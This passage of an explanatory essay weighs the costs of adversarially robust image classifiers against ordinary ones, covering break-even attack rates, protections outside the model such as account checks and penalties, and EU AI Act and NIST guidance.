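For 94 models, no ordinary score existed for the same architecture, so the comparison uses a related architecture. Exact matches alone give average losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used extra training data, which may hide some of the loss.

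Robust models have improved, but slowly. The best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy is 29 percentage points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy is 6 points higher, although the two robust scores come from different attacks. A method that mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network reached 95.2% clean accuracy, the highest of the 98 models in the first row. The newest model on the list dates from 2024, so better ones may exist that nobody has submitted.

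### Whether robust models categorise as people do

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet models to test whether networks that ignore changes people can't see also agree with people more generally. They used an image generator to search for pictures that one model confidently put in one class and another model put in a different class, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes.

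Each model agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The models' agreement with people stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten viewers put in the same class.

The two models compared on each picture always disagree about it, so whenever one matches a person's choice, the other doesn't. The average over all four models therefore has to be 50%, which makes that figure less damning than it sounds. A model that categorised the pictures as people do could still have scored about 86%, with the other models scoring lower, but none of the four came close.

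The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more. The study didn't include ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped. In an earlier experiment with smaller pictures, people mostly agreed with the robust network when it and an ordinary network disagreed. Robust training may therefore bring networks closer to human judgement, but not very close. This is understandable, since the training only constrains a network's outputs for images that differ slightly from real photographs.

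### Choosing between two models

Suppose a company sorts photographs like those in CIFAR-10. It can use the most robust model, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, or the best ordinary one, with 99.5% clean accuracy and, we assume, 0% under attack. Let q be the share of inputs that someone attacks, and let an error under attack cost k times as much as an ordinary error. The cost per 100 inputs, in units of one ordinary error, is

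robust model: 6.4(1 − q) + 24.72kq

ordinary model: 0.5(1 − q) + 100kq.

The two are equal when

q/(1 − q) = 5.9/(75.28k).

If all errors are equally bad (k = 1), the two models perform equally well when 7.3% of inputs are attacked. Below that share, the ordinary model is better. If an error under attack is ten times as bad as one without an attack, the break-even share falls to 0.8%. The same calculation gives higher shares for the other L∞ tests, because robustness reduces accuracy more in those tests.

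| Test | Best ordinary model | Tie if errors cost the same | Tie if attacked errors cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 16.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.1% | 31.9% | 4.5% |

Few products face attacks on 7% of their inputs, but a spam filter or a marketplace's weapon filter easily could. For a car, an error under attack might do thousands of times as much harm as an ordinary one, and the two models would then tie when only a tiny share of signs is attacked. But an ordinary misreading of a stop sign can be as deadly as one caused by an attack. In that case k is 1, and a robust model that makes 13 times as many ordinary errors is a bad choice for a car that hardly anyone attacks.

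Training and running costs raise the break-even point further. If the robust model costs an extra $1 million over 100 million inputs, that adds one cent per input. When 10% of inputs are attacked and k = 1, the robust model prevents about 2.2 errors per 100 inputs, so it pays for itself only if an error costs more than 45 cents.

### How adversaries change the calculation

Adversaries react to the model, so q can change when the company switches models, but the formula treats it as fixed, like the share of foggy days. Suppose the company uses the robust model and finds that 2% of inputs are attacked. With k = 1, the formula predicts 2.5 errors per 100 inputs for the ordinary model and 6.8 for the robust one, so the company switches to the ordinary model. Attackers then discover that every attempt works, and the share of attacked inputs rises to 10%. The ordinary model now makes 10.5 errors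 per 100 inputs, and the company would have done better to stay with the robust one. To compare the models properly, the company needs an estimate of q for each, but it can measure q only for the model it is using.

Attackers can also adapt to the robust model. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, so an attack succeeds on roughly one photograph in four. An attacker who can choose among four unrelated photographs has a 68% chance that at least one works, and with ten photographs the chance is 94%. Attackers can also exceed the budget by adding a sticker or rotating the picture, and the score is weak evidence of how either model would perform against such attacks.

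The ordinary model's 0% accuracy under attack errs in the other direction, because it is for an attacker who has the model's parameters. Suppose instead that attackers lack the parameters and use attacks built on another model, which fool the ordinary model 33% of the time and the robust one 8% of the time. With k = 1, the share of attacked inputs at which the two models tie then rises from 7.3% to 19%.

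### Protections outside the model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should spend their money elsewhere. They use a similar break-even calculation. If the ordinary model has accuracy A, attackers target a share p of inputs and robustness costs z in accuracy, the models tie when

A × p = z.

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. This formula favors the robust model because it assumes that the robust model makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. Under this formula, the two CIFAR-10 models would tie when 5.9% of inputs are attacked, instead of 7.3%.

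They mainly argue that a company can often reduce p, the share of inputs that are attacks, more cheaply than it can make the model robust. It can require a credit card or a verified account before anyone may submit an input, add hand-written rules that are hard to evade while also fooling the model, and retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. To estimate p, it can have people carefully label a random sample of inputs. If they find no attacks among 1,000 inputs, p is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that they would recognise an attack.

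Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate other people, and obtained $77 million. Training the network against small perturbations would not have helped, because the images showed the faces of the people being impersonated. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints, or registration in person followed by a cryptographic key. When striped patterns mislead a car's camera about distance, radar can reveal the error, though it can't read a speed limit sign.

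Penalties work best when combined with a more robust model. The seller described earlier earns $50 from each forbidden advertisement that gets through and spends $1 per attempt. If cropping and relighting work 5% of the time, a $2 deposit that he forfeits with each rejection makes the attempts unprofitable. If he has a gradient tool that works 60% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $72, which would drive away honest sellers. A robust model that cut the tool's success rate to 15% would reduce the deposit needed to about $8.

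### When the model itself has to be robust

Protections outside the model depend on the developer controlling access to it, and some products give up that control. Raff and colleagues describe an antivirus program to which its maker, Cylance, had added a list of trusted files to prevent false alarms. Attackers could extract the list and paste strings from it into malware, much as spammers padded messages with innocent words. Because the program runs on customers' own computers, attackers can test files against it without query limits or human review. Raff and colleagues conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

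They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models are built into other companies' products, because these attract patient, well-funded attackers. A theft of data or parameters can suddenly create the same need. As a company blocks easier kinds of attack, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest option left.

Their overall case is plausible, but its numbers are uncertain because they assigned the likelihood of each kind of attack largely by judgement. They consider white-box evasion impractical for the average company and put its probability close to zero. Gmail's file classifier is a clear exception, because Google had published its parameters. Many companies also build on public models, which gives outsiders a good start. Human review works for a marketplace that can hold a doubtful advertisement until the morning, but it is too slow for some systems,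 such as a car approaching a junction.

### Law and official guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, and the article explicitly lists adversarial examples, data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. It sets no minimum score under attack and doesn't require adversarial training, so a provider could in principle comply through protections outside the model. The article mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to separate vehicle legislation.

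These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, lists three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up reasonably well: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. NIST warns that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data and that all three require a lot of computation. It adds that an organisation may be unable to maximise both accuracy and robustness, and has to decide which matters more for the particular system and its use.
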